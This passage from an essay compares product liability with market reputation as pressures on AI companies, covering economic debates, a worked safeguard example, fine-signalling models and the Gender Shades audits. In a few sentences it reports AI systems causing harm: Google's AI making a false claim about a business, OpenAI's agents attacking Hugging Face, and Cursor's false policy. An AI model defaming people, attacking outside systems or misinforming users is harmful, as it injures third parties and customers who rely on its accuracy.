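Polinsky and Shavell cite one national survey which found that victims receive only 46 cents of every dollar that defendants pay. They compare the liability system to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

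Many victims also have insurance. About 85% of Americans had health insurance at the time, and an insurer that has paid a customer's bills can often take part of the customer's award. Suppose a woman loses $100,000, her insurer pays her $60,000 and she later settles with the manufacturer for $75,000. Under the most common rule, she keeps $40,000 and the insurer takes $35,000, before legal fees.

Polinsky and Shavell think that damages for pain and suffering make customers worse off. If a product has a 1% chance of causing an injury for which a court would award $100,000, its price rises by $1,000. The buyer is in effect buying insurance against pain, which few people choose to buy. In their example, the buyer would be about $366 better off without this insurance.

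They also see little value in compensating small losses, since someone who loses $100 rarely needs the money urgently. By this reasoning, the main economic purpose of letting Claude Code subscribers recover $14 each would be to make Anthropic more careful.

The point about insurance applies less well to AI. Health insurance pays a hospital bill after a car crash, but few people have a policy that would replace a deleted book.

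### Goldberg and Zipursky on redress

Goldberg and Zipursky replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They pointed out that the studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines had measured what happened when courts moved from negligence to stricter rules about defects. None had measured how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all, even over a manufacturer's proven carelessness.

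They also complained that Polinsky and Shavell applied a double standard by demanding statistical proof that liability works while offering mainly examples to show that market pressure does. Customers can also take years to discover a danger. Defective Firestone tyres, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them.

Lawsuits can also strengthen the other pressures on a company. Journalists and regulators sometimes learn about a danger because somebody has sued, so they might be less effective without liability. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study in which executives of large firms said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though they often found it hard to tell what the courts wanted.

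Their main argument, however, is about what a manufacturer owes the person it has injured. One of their examples is a woman who loses a finger in the folding mechanism of a badly designed lawn chair. Other customers may stop buying the chair and a regulator may fine the manufacturer, but neither makes the company answer to her. She can ask politicians for help, but they can ignore her. A lawsuit gives her a forum of her own, in Bovens's terms. The company has to respond, however large it is, and a court can order it to compensate her.

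On this argument, the woman would have a claim to redress even if no lawsuit had ever prevented an injury. But her claim depends on the manufacturer having wronged her, and Goldberg and Zipursky are much less confident about making companies pay when they are not at fault in any sense.

### The rejoinder

In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, the economists Polinsky and Shavell made two fair complaints about their critics, Goldberg and Zipursky. The first was that the critics had attacked a straw man, writing as if Polinsky and Shavell wanted to abolish liability for all widely sold products when they had suggested limiting or abolishing it only for certain ones. The second was that nobody can call the case for liability easy without weighing its legal costs.

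Polinsky and Shavell's defence of the statistics is less convincing. They reason that if the threat of negligence claims had made manufacturers careful, stricter rules should have made them more careful still, and accident rates should have fallen. This assumes that manufacturers still had worthwhile precautions left to take. If negligence law had already led them to take nearly all of these, the stricter rules would have had little effect on accident rates, which is what researchers found.

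The economists raised three doubts about redress in a footnote. The first is that perhaps only a company's employees, not the company itself, can be morally responsible. The second is that a company with liability insurance doesn't pay directly for the harm it causes, and the third is that the victim's own insurer may take much of the award. The last two are reasonable as far as money goes, but an insured company still has to hand over its documents and explain itself, which is a large part of what Goldberg and Zipursky value.

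Each side also thought the burden of proof lay with the other. Polinsky and Shavell argued that courts had never properly justified product liability, so questioning it should not require much evidence. Their opponents thought that anyone who wants to remove an established right needs strong evidence. The three studies do not provide such evidence, although they give good reason to doubt that ever stricter liability will keep making products safer.

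### A precaution worth $500,000

A hypothetical example shows when a company needs both kinds of pressure. Suppose an AI company can spend $300,000 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $10 million harm from 8% to 3%. The safeguard prevents $500,000 of expected harm (5% of $10 million), which is $200,000 more than it costs.

The company, however, will compare the safeguard's price with its own expected losses. If the harm would cost it $2 million in lost business, the safeguard saves it 5% of that, or $100,000. That is less than the safeguard's price, so a company that thinks only about money will not buy it.

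Now suppose that the victims have a 50% chance of winning full compensation. Expected damages are then $5 million, which gives the company another $250,000 of reason to act. The total is $350,000, so it buys the safeguard, though neither pressure would have been enough alone. In general, it will do so if

0.05 × (lost business + expected damages) > $300,000,

which means that one incident has to cost the company more than $6 million.

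| Situation | Lost business | Expected damages | Reason to act | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 million | $5 million | $350,000 | Yes |
| Nobody can sue | $2 million | $0 | $100,000 | No |
| Only a quarter of customers hear about the harm | $0.5 million | $5 million | $275,000 | No |
| Contracts prevent 60% of customers from leaving | $0.8 million | $5 million | $290,000 | No |
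| The chance of a successful claim is 30% | $2 million | $3 million | $250,000 | No |
| Customers can leave easily, and nobody can sue | $7 million | $0 | $350,000 | Yes |
| The victims are not customers | $0 | $5 million | $250,000 | No |
| The victims are not customers, and the chance of a successful claim is 70% | $0 | $7 million | $350,000 | Yes |

The example can also include legal costs. With the safeguard in place, there is still a 3% chance of harm, so the company can expect to pay $150,000 in damages. If legal expenses match the damages, as Polinsky and Shavell estimate, they add another $150,000. In the original example, liability leads the company to buy a safeguard that is worth $200,000 more than it costs, so society still comes out $50,000 ahead after legal expenses.

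If customers can leave easily, the company buys the safeguard even without the threat of lawsuits, so allowing them would add $150,000 in legal expenses without making anyone safer. This example illustrates the economists' objection, which is strongest where customers notice failures and can act on them.

Abolishing liability would also weaken market pressure if customers learn about the harm partly through lawsuits. If half of the lost business in the original example depends on what comes out in court, the company's market incentive to act would fall from $100,000 to $50,000. Shapira argues more generally in *Law and Reputation* that the strength of market forces depends partly on the legal system, so we can't assume that the market would work as before without the threat of litigation.

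### How liability can make reputation cheaper

When customers punish a company by refusing to buy a useful product, they lose its benefits. People often overlook this loss when they think of reputation as a cheap alternative to the courts. An abstract in Public Citizen's *Paper on Formal and Informal Sanctions in Consumer Protection* describes the choice between the courts and reputation as a choice between two kinds of waste, spending resources on litigation and losing trades that would have benefited both sides.

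*Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2016) presents a model in which safety through reputation requires this kind of punishment. Liability reduces how much punishment is needed. In the safeguard example, customers acting alone would have to withdraw more than $6 million of business. If the company also expects to pay $5 million in damages, customers need to withdraw only a little over $1 million. More people can therefore keep using a product they like, while the company still has enough reason to be careful.

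Ganuza and colleagues found that any rule imposing liability after a harm makes reputation work better than it would alone. Negligence lowers the cost of reputational punishment more than strict liability does, and courts' mistakes reduce the benefit. So although law and reputation are partly substitutes, as Polinsky and Shavell assume, they are also complements.

Baker and Choi (2018), in *Reputation and Litigation*, asked which kind of punishment customers should rely on when they can't see how much care a company takes. The company can promise to pay damages if the product is bad, as with a warranty, or customers can punish it by leaving, or both. One advantage of legal punishment is that higher damages increase what the company pays in lawsuits that would have happened anyway, though they also lead more people to sue, which is expensive.

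Suppose 40 customers would each sue a company for $10,000. If damages rise to $12,000, ten more sue, and the company's total bill rises from $400,000 to $600,000. Of the extra $200,000, $80,000 comes from the first 40 lawsuits and requires no additional ones. Baker and Choi found that stronger reputational punishment has no such effect. Litigation can therefore be the better way to increase pressure on a company, even when going to court is costly.

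Customers can rely on market pressure only if the company's promise to pay is credible. AI companies' standard terms mostly disclaim warranties and cap damages instead.

### What a fine tells customers

Legal penalties can also change what customers infer from a company's behaviour. In *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, Iacobucci (2014) modelled companies for which obeying a rule is either cheap or expensive. Customers cannot see a company's costs, but they can see whether it obeys, and they prefer to deal with companies that can obey cheaply.

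Suppose the law requires a safety test that costs a well-run company $7 million and a badly run one $12 million. A company will later earn $10 million if customers know it is well run, $4 million if they know it is badly run, and $7 million if they cannot tell. The expected fine for skipping the test is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

| Expected fine | Who does the test | Reputational cost of skipping it |
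|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nobody | At most $3 million |
| $5 million | Only well-run companies | $6 million |
| $10 million | Everyone | At most $3 million |

Without a fine, every company skips the test, so customers learn nothing from a company skipping it. With a moderate fine, only the well-run companies do the test, so customers can tell that a company that skips it is badly run. With a heavy fine, the badly run companies do the test too, and customers can no longer tell the two apart.

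The pattern depends on how companies' costs vary. In another version of Iacobucci's model, the reputational loss first shrinks and then grows as fines rise. A lawmaker therefore cannot simply subtract a company's expected reputational loss from its fine, because changing the fine also changes the loss.

Customers learn less when few offenders get caught. In a hypothetical market, half of all companies are careless and customers hear about misconduct only through penalties. If courts catch 10% of the careless companies, a company with a clean record has a 53% chance of being careful, barely above the 50% chance for a company chosen at random. If they catch 80%, the chance is 83%. Fluet and Mungan (2022), in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions*, also found that a lower chance of punishment reduces reputational losses, because customers then learn less from verdicts. This counts against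 relying on rare but enormous fines.

Confidential settlements, like those in the Character.AI cases, also keep information from other customers. Polinsky and Shavell mention in their rejoinder that Graham's proposals for car safety included a ban on confidential product liability settlements.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Economists usually measure reputational loss through share prices. If a company's market value falls by $90 million when a regulator announces a $10 million fine, they attribute the other $80 million, less any compensation and legal costs, to lost trust. The method doesn't work for a privately owned AI company with no share price. Iacobucci thinks it can also understate the loss, because it compares the company's value after the news with its value before, rather than with what it would have been worth if customers had seen it behave well.

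Five studies concluded that misconduct causes a significant reputational loss only when it harms people who deal with the company. One, by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, examined companies punished by British financial regulators. When the victims were customers or investors, the company's market value fell by many times the fine, but investors hardly reacted when the victims were outsiders.

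Polinsky and Shavell predicted that market pressure would be weaker when a company harms strangers than when it harms its customers. A pizza restaurant loses business if its food poisons customers, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. They therefore think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers. Google's AI generated a false claim that Wolf River Electric had been sued, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even people who fully accept Polinsky and Shavell's argument about customers have good reason to want a legal remedy for these companies.

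Some cases do not fit on either side. A child who talks to a chatbot is a user, but the parent may not know and so cannot switch the child to another product. The translator whose chapters were deleted can switch, but she learns that she should have only after losing her work.

### The facial-analysis audit of 2019

*Gender Shades* (2018), an older experiment in public criticism, offers more direct evidence about AI. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classifies faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but more than 20% of darker-skinned women. The researchers named the companies when they published the results.

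Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results the following year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study? | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
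| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study released new versions within seven months of it, without a court order. The two companies it had not named did worse than any of those three.

This is good evidence that naming companies can work, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so the results do not show whether those two companies were improving too. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed, and could have concentrated on passing it.

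The women whose faces the software misjudged were mostly not its customers, who were businesses and public bodies. The named companies improved the software anyway, so companies sometimes respond to harm done to people who don't buy from them. This was probably because buyers wanted accurate results for their own purposes, and because the researchers had reduced the problem to one number per company, which made the failure easy to report and the companies easy to compare.

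### Recent evidence from AI companies

The audit is old by the standards of AI, and it covered a narrow task with a clear right answer. The failures of 2024 to 2026 offer newer but less systematic evidence. Cursor and OpenAI reacted within days to failures that customers could see, describe to each other and escape by switching to a competitor. Anthropic took about seven weeks to undo everything that had made Claude Code worse, though its customers could leave just as easily.

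If Wolf River's and Starbuck's allegations against Google are true, outsiders waited longer. A few well-known cases cannot establish a rule, but these are consistent with the share-price studies.

There is less evidence that bad publicity does lasting damage to an AI company. Cursor, for example, soon recovered. Its prompt apology may have saved its reputation, in which case market pressure worked well. But most customers may never have heard about the false policy, or may not have cared much, which would be a reason to rely less on reputation next time.
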